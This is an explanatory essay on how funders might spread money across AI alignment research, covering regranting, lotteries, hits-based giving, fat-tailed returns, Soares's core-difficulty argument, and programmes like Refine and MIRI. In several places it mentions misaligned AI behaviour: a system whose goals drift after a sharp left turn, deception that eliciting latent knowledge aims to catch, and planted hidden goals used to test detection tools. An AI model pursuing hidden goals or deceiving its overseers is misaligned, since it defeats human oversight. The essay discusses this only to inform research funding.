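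Other tests also score models by how closely they match researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature of several research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models often found the directions researchers were pursuing but were much worse at finding the specific approaches. Since the standard was what researchers published, a model with better taste than the whole field would also have scored badly. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 machine-learning proposals and used conference reviewers' scores as the standard of methodological soundness. A funder who adopts a model because it does well on such tests gets more of the reviewers' judgement, including any biases they share.

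### Regranting, lotteries and vetoes

A foundation can also delegate decisions through regranting, in which it gives several people a sum each to grant as they see fit. The FTX Future Fund ran a large regranting programme in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it collapsed.

Suppose the funder with $30 million gives $10 million each to three regrantors, who each put everything on the framing they like best. If two choose A and one chooses B, the chance of success under the original credences is 0.434, which is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best split, and no one has to calculate that split. If all three choose A, the chance is 0.388, the same as if the funder had backed A alone. A $10 million funder with the original credences should choose A, so three regrantors who share the foundation's outlook and ignore one another's grants will all choose A. Regranting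 therefore protects a foundation from its own errors only if it picks people who disagree with it, and most foundations would find it easier to pick people they already trust. Regrantors may also favour their friends, and checking for this takes up some of the staff time that regranting was meant to save.

Krakovna suggested another way to keep safety funding diverse, a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for years to award small grants for unconventional medical research. Lotteries suit the Australian results, where panels could identify the weak majority but many of the remaining decisions depended on luck. They also stop reviewers from steering every marginal decision towards the framings they know.

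A lottery discards whatever information the reviewers had. With a shrinkage fraction of 0.09, the correlation between a proposal's score and its true value is the square root of that, 0.3. Choosing the top-scoring proposal out of ten then gains about 0.46 standard deviations of true value over choosing at random, while a perfect judge would gain 1.54. Even reviewers this noisy capture 30% of the possible gain, which is a lot to give up when a single grant may be worth millions. A lottery makes sense for near ties, or for a funder who thinks the reviewers' shared bias is worse than their noise. It also can't help a framing whose proposals don't pass the filter, so a theorist would want to know who sets the filter before agreeing to a lottery.

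Committee rules matter for the same reason. Imagine that a third of qualified reviewers would support a proposal from framing C, and that four of them vote on it independently. If each has a veto, the proposal passes about 1% of the time. If one supporter is enough, it passes 80% of the time. A foundation could hire a varied staff and still fund only what nobody objects to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids this by designing its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the rest are not. (Funders can also share evaluations with one another, which spreads good judgements and bad ones alike.)

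But funding any proposal that has one champion brings back the optimizer's curse. The most enthusiastic of four equally noisy evaluators will overestimate a proposal by about one standard deviation of their error on average, so the champion's score should be shrunk more than an average of all four scores. The rule is also dangerous when a project could do harm. If three reviewers think an experiment would mainly help companies build dangerous systems faster, the fourth's enthusiasm is a poor reason to fund it. A foundation could still let reviewers veto projects they consider harmful, but not projects they merely expect to fail. Reviewers would then have to explain which objection they were making, and some would probably learn to call any project they disliked harmful.

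## Back many long shots for a few large successes

Most committees are unlikely to fund a project that one evaluator loves and the others expect to fail. Some funders seek such projects because they expect a few enormous successes to do most of the good and make up for many failures. They call this hits-based giving. It is risk-neutral, like choosing the funding split with the highest overall chance of success, but it also assumes that value is spread unevenly among projects.

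### Why a foundation might expect to fail often

Open Philanthropy adopted the approach in 2016, when it said it was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failure. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths with another of the same size that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and will otherwise achieve nothing. The foundation considers them equally promising.

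There are several reasons to expect many of the best grants to be risky. Katharine McCormick funded the research behind the birth control pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. The Rockefeller Foundation's work on crops started the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Foundations don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can wait decades for a result. An idea with strong evidence and wide appeal has probably been funded already.

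Coefficient Giving began supporting David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017 and counts that support among its hits. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coefficient Giving's misses include advocacy for pandemic preparedness, where most of the proposed government funding never came through.

The foundation doesn't require its staff to agree on a grant, and it often defers to whoever knows the subject best. But it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like, and it prefers people with strong track records. Both criteria could count against an unfamiliar framing of alignment. Soares wants basic research into how a general intelligence comes to have goals, and a researcher who doesn't yet understand the question may be unable to say what an answer would look like. Few people have a track record in a new framing, either.

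The current policy is a little more cautious than the 90% figure suggests. Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favour safer grants. fundsforNGOs (2025) also reports a lesson from its experience that grants of middling risk can be as cost-effective as proven programmes or long shots.

### Venture capital and fat tails

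Venture capitalists invest in many young companies and earn much of their return from a few. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, found that returns were even more concentrated across hundreds of funds, with about 6% of investments generating about 60% of returns. The best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did, but their big winners returned almost 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times at good funds.

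Statisticians call distributions like this fat-tailed. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects worth more than x is

(m/x)^α

where m is the value of the least valuable project. The tail index, α, measures how quickly projects become rarer as their value rises, so a lower index means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the top fraction q of projects holds this share of the total value:

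q^(1 − 1/α)

At a tail index of 1.5, the top tenth of projects accounts for 46% of the value (0.1^(1/3)). At 1.16, the top tenth accounts for 73% and the top fifth for 80%, which is the 80/20 rule. Nine in ten projects are worth less than the average at that index, so a funder who judged the portfolio by a few typical grants would badly underrate it.

If returns follow a Pareto curve, the shares that Kerr and Dixon report imply a tail index between 1.2 and 1.3. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits a fatter tail to early-stage investments, with an index of 1.05. That curve implies that 67% of investments lose money and 3% return more than ten times their cost. The actual figures are 65% and 4% in the data that Levine (2020) discusses in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*.

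Even when a few investments produce most of the returns, investors may not be able to identify them in advance. At one successful firm, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores partners gave startups when they first invested and the eventual returns. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, compared real portfolios with simulated ones that replaced each company with a random one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely to achieve very high returns.

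This result is encouraging for a funder that distrusts its own judgement, because it suggests that a funder loses little by choosing widely. But the simulation drew only on companies that investors had already decided to fund, so it doesn't show that a foundation could skip screening proposals. It also measured success by how much more money a company raised in its next round, which is a rough substitute for profit.

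### How uneven is science?

Scientific papers also differ enormously in influence, at least as measured by citations. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, studied 418,438 physics papers and found a tail index of about 2.15, although the most famous papers received even more citations than a Pareto distribution with that index predicts. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) rejects a Pareto distribution for around half the fields it examines, and where one fits, the index ranges from about 2.2 to 3.7. Extreme successes therefore seem to matter less in most sciences than in venture capital.

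Citations may be more unevenly distributed in work involving AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that the top fifth of papers that use AI receive about 80% of those papers' citations. *Whose fairness?* (2026) reports a median of 9 citations per paper and a mean of 93.5 in research on bias in AI, a field close to alignment.

The case for many small grants depends on what larger ones achieve. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian researchers in three disciplines. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their most cited paper to get 58% more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant. But two researchers with average grants had two chances at a famous paper, and the more cited of their two top papers got more citations than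 the richer researcher's. The number of highly cited papers was also 20% higher from two small grants than from one large grant.

These researchers had university posts, and the grants paid for things like supplies, fieldwork and students. If their grants were halved, they would still have jobs and smaller laboratories, but an independent alignment researcher might be left without either. The Canadian agency also didn't assign grants at random, so differences between the researchers could explain some of the result.

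### Twenty grants or ten

Suppose the funder with $30 million makes twenty grants of $1.5 million. Each has an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, and one success is enough. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If the funder makes ten grants of $3 million instead, each needs a 9.75% chance of success to match this, which is the chance that at least one of two 5% grants succeeds (1 − 0.95²). The larger grants are therefore better only if doubling the money almost doubles the chance of success.

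If a grant's chance of success follows the same form of curve as in the three-framing example, the two plans are equally likely to succeed. Small grants do better if returns diminish faster than that. In the Canadian data, doubling a grant multiplied the number of highly cited papers by about 1.67. If doubling a grant multiplied the chance of solving alignment by the same factor, each $3 million grant would have an 8.3% chance, and ten would have a 58% chance of at least one success.

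A portfolio of long shots also has to be large. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, the donation adviser Jack Lewars calculates that five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big hit, have an 82% chance of producing none. A donor would need 57 such grants for a 90% chance of at least one.

Small donors can back many projects by pooling their money. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants with just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. EA Funds replaced it in August 2026 with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

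### Many bets on one framing

Twenty grants are much less likely to produce a success if they all depend on the same framing. Suppose they all go to framing A and each has a 10% chance of success if A is right. Since the funder's credence in A is 0.5, each grant still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 0.44

instead of 0.64, and no number of extra grants can raise it above 0.5.

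Now suppose the funder moves six of the grants to B and three to C, where each would also have a 10% chance of success if its framing were right. The chance of at least one success rises to 54%. But each grant to B has only a 3% chance overall, and each grant to C only 2%, so a hits-based funder who ranked proposals one at a time would have rejected all nine.

Funding many projects within one framing protects against choosing the wrong method. If the problem is to specify a good objective, for example, debate might work where training from human feedback fails. But if the framing is wrong about the problem, all the projects can fail for the same reason.

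### AE Studio's neglected approaches

The most explicit case for long shots in alignment comes from AE Studio, a software company that funds alignment research with profits from its consulting work. It wants to take "many shots on goal" because it thinks researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that the leading agendas may be stuck on ideas that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

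To support backing many long shots, AE Studio calculates that if 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%.

The company lists ten ideas. One is to work out how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI. Another is to train AI on signals read from people's brains, and a third is to use brain–computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on the programme.

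The 63% is the chance that the list includes a crucial approach, not that someone makes it work. If each grant has a 10% chance of carrying a crucial approach through to a usable result, funding all 100 gives only a 9.5% chance of success. The calculation also leaves out how funding more approaches shrinks each grant. A $30 million budget gives each of 100 approaches $300,000, but each of 1,000 only $30,000, which would cover little more than a pilot.

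AE Studio acknowledges that it assumed independence for simplicity. At least five of its ten ideas draw on neuroscience or brain–computer interfaces, so they could all disappoint if we can learn little about AI from brains. Suppose all 100 approaches rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 5% chance of being crucial if the assumption is true. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls from 63% to 20%.

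An approach may also be neglected because well-informed people considered it and decided against it. AE Studio partly addresses this by providing researchers with engineers and computing power, so they can test ideas quickly and see which ones work. A cheap pilot can be worth funding even if the full project isn't.

### Learning which bets paid

Venture capitalists rely on the same logic. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 more than it costs on average, so the experiment is worth running for anything under $89. Investors put in a little at first, abandon most companies and put much more into the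 few that do well.

This works only if the early result is informative. In the example, a good result that left the chance of success below 1.1% would be worthless, because the investor would still stop.

Alignment funders can often run informative tests within a framing. For example, if a tool for detecting hidden goals can't find a goal that researchers planted in a model, a funder who believes in such tools can stop paying for that particular tool. Tests that decide between framings are much harder to find, as the story of OpenMind illustrates.

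Investors eventually find out what each company was worth, when it is bought, goes public or goes bankrupt. Alignment funders may never get an answer. If no catastrophe happens, people can disagree about whether a grant prevented it or the danger never existed. They already disagree about training from human feedback, which is probably alignment research's most widely used product. It looks like a success to someone who thinks the problem is specifying objectives, but AE Studio thinks it shapes how a model behaves without aligning the model underneath.

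Without prices, donors are also slow to drop failures. Lewars thinks they find it easier to keep funding a disappointing charity than to admit a mistake.

Following the venture model closely could narrow the range of framings that get funded. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied investors who began giving small sums to more startups and abandoning them more readily. Innovation shifted towards products whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies whose early tests cost more and reveal less. In alignment, the same method would favour experiments on current models over mathematical theory, even if the experimenters are wrong about the problem.

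### Limited gains and possible harm

The benefit of an alignment grant is limited, because the most it can do is eliminate the chance of catastrophe. An investor who finds two companies like Google makes twice as much money as one who finds a single one, but an alignment funder who finds two complete solutions has little use for the second.

Limits like this matter because outcomes that almost never happen can account for much of a fat-tailed distribution's average. If the venture curve with a tail index of 1.05 continued without limit, the average investment would return 7.35 times its cost. But real returns top out somewhere between 50 and 1,000 times cost. Capping returns at 1,000 times cost changes the result of fewer than one investment in 4,000, yet it lowers the average to 2.6 times cost.

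The limit weakens the argument for backing long shots but doesn't defeat it, because grants can still differ greatly in value. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the least useful grant reduces it by 0.02 percentage points. The best possible grant is 1,000 times as valuable. With a tail index of 1.16 and values capped at 1,000 times the minimum, the top tenth of grants accounts for 62% of the total value, compared with 73% without the cap. If the least useful grant instead reduces the chance by 0.2 percentage points, the top tenth's share is 54%.

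A more serious difference is the harm a grant can do. A shareholder in a limited company can lose only the money invested, however much damage the company does. A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed out that grants aimed at catastrophic risks have no such limit on losses, because they can spread dangerous information, speed up AI development or intensify competition between laboratories. AE Studio warns that several of its own ideas could be dangerous. For example, an interface that makes people more capable would also help people with bad intentions. The company also looks for alignment methods that make models more capable, so that developers have a reason to keep them, but a funder who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count that as a harm.

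Suppose that each grant has a 5% chance of success and a separate outcome, with a 2% chance, in which it does harm that no success can undo. With twenty grants, the chance of a success without any such harm is

0.98^20 − 0.93^20 = 0.43

compared with 0.64 if the grants are harmless. More grants help only up to about 24. With 100, the chance falls to 13%, because at least one of them will probably do damage. Few grants are likely to be that dangerous, but a funder who backs many long shots has a strong reason to let reviewers veto the harmful ones.

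### Evidence from alignment grants

Nobody has measured how the value of alignment grants is distributed. Citations are the nearest substitute, but they measure attention rather than value. A paper on how to train a popular model may get thousands of citations without making anyone safer, and a result that leads one laboratory to abandon a dangerous design might get very few.

People have tried to evaluate grants directly. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's record. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the outcomes of the fund's early grants, but used only public information to keep the cost down. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* still describes impact in this field as hard to measure.

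Results from global health, where measurement is easier, are mixed. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, Toby Ord found that the best health intervention was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine research programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, a well-evidenced charity that distributes bed nets. Three did better than the charity, by a factor of two on one set of assumptions and up to thirty on another, and the other four did considerably worse. Tomasik doubts that most charities differ by more than 10 to 100 times, because indirect effects account for much of what they achieve and someone else might have funded the best opportunities anyway.

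An alignment funder could ask specialists from several framings to score the same set of old grants. If they agreed that a few grants had done most of the good, that would support backing many long shots for a few large successes. If each framing's specialists picked different grants, this would show that the value of a success depends on the framing, and that the funder can't rank long shots without first deciding how much credence each framing deserves.

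## Hedging is worthless if most framings miss the core difficulty

In the three-framing example, one of A, B or C is guaranteed to be right, so a hedged budget always funds some useful work. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, argued that real funders have no such guarantee. He reviewed about a dozen research plans and concluded that most would not address the problem he expects to be fatal, even if they succeeded on their own terms.

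In a sharp left turn, an AI's abilities generalise further than its good behaviour does. If this is the core difficulty, the problem that decides whether alignment succeeds, then a funder who spreads money among plans that ignore it is funding several plans that would all fail.

### Plans that leave the problem where it was

Soares's simplest test case is an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and this AI doesn't have to accept limits, so it should be easier to build than one that makes two strawberries and stops. Soares thinks nobody has any idea how to build even the diamond-making AI. Training could produce a system that makes diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects it to start pursuing something else once its abilities grow rapidly. Proposals to train AI to be truthful therefore face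 a harder version of an unsolved problem, since truth is much harder to define than diamond.

Soares thinks other plans assume that the core difficulty won't arise. In eliciting latent knowledge, developers train one AI system to report what another knows, so that they can catch deception early and correct it. Soares objects that the system being studied may get its new abilities from somewhere other than training, as humans got much of theirs from culture rather than genes. Its concepts may also change so much that the reporting system can no longer interpret them. Eric Drexler proposes avoiding the problem by dividing AI into narrow services. Soares expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will be general enough to bring the whole problem back.

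Soares made some exceptions. John Wentworth studies whether very different minds tend to form the same concepts. If they do, people might be able to identify an alien system's concepts and get the system to pursue one of them. Soares doesn't expect this to work, but thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it did. He would say the same of interpretability if researchers aimed to understand a mind well enough to reshape it. He supports their current work, but thinks most of them are aiming lower than that.

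So he objects to which agendas funders spread their money over. If a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas were each aimed at the core difficulty, he would start to think the odds were good, even if he doubted every one of them. A hundred independent agendas with a 2% chance each have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, while five have a 10% chance. He considers the problem "normally hard" and attributes his pessimism to how few people work on it.

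Soares also said that solving the core difficulty is necessary but not sufficient, and that he endorses work on other real problems. His position still implies a strong preference for spending the next dollar on the core difficulty. Suppose the core difficulty has a 10% chance of being solved and everything else that success requires has a 50% chance, which makes 5% overall. Raising the chance of solving the core difficulty by 10 percentage points would bring the total to 10%, while the same increase for everything else would bring it to only 6%.

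### How a field could drift away from its hardest problem

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) suggests how a field full of sincere people could miss the core difficulty. Wentworth compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

In his story, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, understands why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results. He keeps going and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, but anyone can see he is making progress on something.

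Selection of this kind adds up over time. If 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second give up, then after two years 2 researchers remain on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. A funder who then hedges across the existing agendas, in proportion to how many good applicants each has, will put 94% of the money into the easy problems.

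Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. In his account, many newcomers glimpse the hard problem, don't see where to start, and turn to something easier within seconds. They justify this afterwards, for example by saying that their work will help with near-term AI and that those systems will solve the rest. He thinks companies also select ideas, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever account of alignment best fits that goal.

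His remedy is more about who does the research than which agendas they pursue. He blames recruitment through student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing good as efficiently as possible. He wants people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the present field. A funder who accepted this would spend less on choosing among proposals and more on recruiting different people to write them.

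Wentworth's account rests mostly on his own observation. He said at the outset that he would take the field's failure for granted and speculate about what goes on in researchers' heads. One later reviewer objected that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in a leading training programme, and that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible attention to what can be done. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem. An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly.

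### Disputes about the diagnosis

Several of the researchers Soares discussed agreed that their work did not address the sharp left turn. A contributor to the proposal for truthful AI said it was never meant as a plan for the central problem. Someone working on eliciting latent knowledge said that work was aimed at specifying objectives. Rohin Shah, whom Soares also discussed, said he ignored the scenario mainly because he thought it unlikely. These researchers disagree with Soares mainly about what their work will need to accomplish.

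Christiano made the most detailed objection. He had looked for ways an AI could gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for solutions internally, competition between patterns of thought, reasoning about how to think better, and building new algorithms. He found real problems in these, but none that obviously defeated his approach. He said existing alignment plans already fail for simpler reasons that people can state exactly. He had seen no plan that avoided those failures and then failed because of something best described as a sharp left turn. He therefore preferred to find the hardest difficulty that researchers can describe concretely, work on it, and repeat.

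Wentworth replied that describing the difficulty properly may be the hard part, in which case this method skips it. Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, which need not be formal. Their disagreement matters to a funder because someone has to decide which proposals address the core difficulty. If only people who share Soares's intuitions can tell, the funder must hire them or take their word for it. Even they can misjudge a colleague's work. Soares apologised in advance for arguing with imaginary versions of most of the people he discussed, and Wentworth said Soares had misdescribed how Wentworth spent his time.

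Partial solutions might also be enough. Christiano argued that an AI which is still well aligned when it starts inventing new ways to think will take on the problem of staying aligned itself. Researchers would then need only to leave it in a good position to solve that problem, much as they would for future people, rather than solve it for every later system. This reply is attractive if alignment can hold up to that point, which Soares doubts.

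Some people think events since 2022 have favoured the optimists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that some of the old worries do not apply to language models and guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, but doubts that the rest will be finished in time. As with OpenMind, good behaviour in current models can't settle the dispute.

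### An 80% chance that all three miss

Soares's diagnosis is itself a framing, so a funder who is unsure about it can give it a credence like any other. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, once put his credence in it at perhaps 20%. Suppose the funder in the example is much more worried and sees a 0.8 chance that A, B and C all miss the core difficulty. Dividing the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions as before gives credences of 0.1 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.04 for C.

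Every result that depends on the three framings falls to a fifth of its earlier value. Backing A alone now has a 7.8% chance of success, and the best split has 8.7%. The gain from hedging falls from 4.6 percentage points to 0.9.

But the best split hasn't changed, and neither has the larger budget that a funder who backed only A would need to match it. If the three framings were the only things to fund, the core-difficulty argument would make the funder more pessimistic without changing how they allocate the money. The argument matters in practice only if there is a better use for the money.

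One candidate is to search for new framings. Suppose this is ten times less productive per dollar than work on a known framing, because most of the ideas will lead nowhere and the good ones will still need developing. If A, B and C all miss, spending s million dollars on search has a success chance of

1 − e^(−s/200)

The first million dollars then adds about 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success if spent on A, 0.4 on search, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C. As before, the funder starts with A. After about $4.5 million, A's marginal value has fallen to that of search, and the funder then gives search ten of every eleven additional dollars because its returns diminish ten times more slowly than A's. The final split is $23.2 million for search and $6.8 million for A. B and C get nothing, and B would get money only if the budget exceeded about $68 million.

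The chance of success under this plan is 11.6%, compared with 8.7% for the best hedge among the known framings. So search adds 2.9 points, about three times as much as hedging did. These results depend heavily on the factor of ten, which is invented.

| Value of a search dollar, relative to one spent on the right known framing | To search | To A | To B | To C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
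| One fifth | $30m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.207 |
| One tenth | $23.2m | $6.8m | 0 | 0 | 0.116 |
| One fifteenth | $13.3m | $13.5m | $3.2m | 0 | 0.093 |
| One twentieth | $3.1m | $18.5m | $8.3m | $0.2m | 0.087 |
| One twenty-fifth | 0 | $19.5m | $9.3m | $1.2m | 0.087 |

(Rounding leaves some rows slightly off $30 million.)

Search should get the whole budget if a search dollar is worth more than about a sixth of an ordinary dollar, and nothing if it is worth less than about one twenty-first. The chance that all three framings miss the core difficulty matters as much. If a search dollar is worth a tenth of an ordinary one, search should get money only if that chance is above about 65%. A funder who shared Ngo's estimate of 20% would spend nothing on search and would keep four fifths of the original gain from hedging.

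The calculation also treats money spent on a wrong framing as wasted. Adam Shimi, who led a research team at the AI safety company Conjecture, thought this was a poor description of science. He didn't expect any current approach to solve alignment, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes" that later researchers could build on, and argued that difficult discoveries usually draw on evidence from several attempts. If he is right, B has some value even if its framing is wrong. Moving $3 million from search to B lowers the overall chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point. What people learn from B would offset that loss if it made the remaining search a little over 3% more productive.

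That is a low bar, and it is probably the best defence of hedging for someone who otherwise agrees with Soares. But Wentworth's story suggests this defence could fail, because Bob learns little from a mistake he never discovers.

### Refine

Shimi also ran Refine, the clearest test of whether funding can produce new framings. The programme ran from August to October 2022, hosted by Conjecture and funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted it to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and thought other programmes were unlikely to do so because they matched newcomers with established researchers. A newcomer who learns the field from one mentor tends to absorb that mentor's view of the problem.

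Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, instead of specialists. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, the programme selected people first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to strange and different ideas, and only then for understanding alignment. It gave participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. Over the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and then either developed it or wrote up what they had learned and started another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, agreed to judge some of the results.

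Five people participated, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) scored the program zero out of five because none of its participants met the target. Two left with their own research bets, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still working one out, the fourth had found a neglected opportunity in fieldbuilding, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

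He was happy with much else about the programme. Its participants published about 25 posts on the field's main forum, all said they would highly recommend the programme, and several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. He expected most of them to make useful contributions.

Shimi blamed the failure on not pursuing the target hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, a neighbouring community interested in reasoning and AI, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he considered essential, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of independent research, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also thought he should have begun with structured exercises, a survey of existing work and a determined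 effort to find flaws in everyone's understanding of the problem.

He also came to doubt Refine's aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had his own ideas about that question and decided to work on them instead, so Refine had no second cohort.

Five people are too few to tell us much about how productive the search for new agendas is. If each participant had a one in ten chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. Even if each had a 45% chance, the group would produce none about one time in twenty. One reader thought that three months was clearly too short, and expected few wholly new directions even from a programme that did everything right.

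The factor of ten in the example requires much less success than Refine aimed for. Suppose each participant costs $100,000 in total, an invented but plausible figure. Search is then as productive as the example assumes if one participant in 2,000 eventually leads to a solution, given that A, B and C all miss the core difficulty. That could mean that one participant in ten founds a new agenda and one in 200 of those agendas works. Refine provides weak evidence about the first rate and none about the second.

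### Other attempts to search

A more recent programme, AFFINE, set no target. The month-long seminar in 2026 brought together thirty people to think about the foundations of alignment and teach one another. Its mentors included Ngo and Linda Linsefors, a former Refine participant. *AFFINE* explains that status and funding go to work whose value others can quickly see, which pushes newcomers to accept an existing framing too early. It also argues that AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems, so finding the right questions is the skill most worth teaching people.

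Participants in AFFINE's seminar were at first sceptical that nobody would judge their output. By the end they were filling whiteboards instead of writing papers, which the organisers took as a good sign. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. Refine's participants were enthusiastic too, so a programme can be rated highly without producing new agendas, and AFFINE's organisers concede that they can't measure their main goal. The organisers plan another seminar and a longer fellowship, which would be a fairer test.

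The longest search took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. Technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decision-making, a clear success whose ideas spread through the field. The employee also thought an ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it produced essentially nothing. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2022 he estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, research of this kind would take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He added that fifty people might do much better than the three to six then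 trying.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that supposedly pragmatic alignment research did a great deal to speed up AI, and that no common definition of alignment research now picks out work that is reliably good for the world. If so, spreading money across the mainstream agendas could do harm as well as fail to address the core difficulty. He is excited, however, about using agent foundations to align neural networks that developers build without understanding them.

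Readers of Ngo's earlier retrospective, also called *What just happened?*, were divided. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, and that a subject nobody understands looks much like one that is truly messy. Another reader noted that hardly anyone had seriously tried to develop one. But a mathematician who produced some of the early results said that agent foundations had little connection to current AI systems and was "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. A funder should give that opinion some weight, because the mathematician had good reason to think well of the subject.

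### Slowing AI down instead

MIRI's own leaders have largely stopped betting on search. In 2022, Soares thought that it was years too late to persuade AI companies not to race and that global regulation couldn't be done, although he encouraged people to prove him wrong. Since 2024, MIRI has worked mainly to convince policymakers and the public that the world needs to halt development of the most advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its governance team, compared four possible futures and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one where countries build an off switch and agree to halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) repeats that conclusion and describes the team's draft treaty.

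Some people inside the companies share part of this worry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, not fake. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company has no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems. A company can lack a solution and still be on the right track, so this admission supports caution more than it supports Soares's diagnosis.

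A halt would not remove the need for research. As a former employee has explained, MIRI does not want a halt to last forever and still does some technical work. A halt would make research more valuable by giving people time to finish it, and would itself be more useful if someone used that time.

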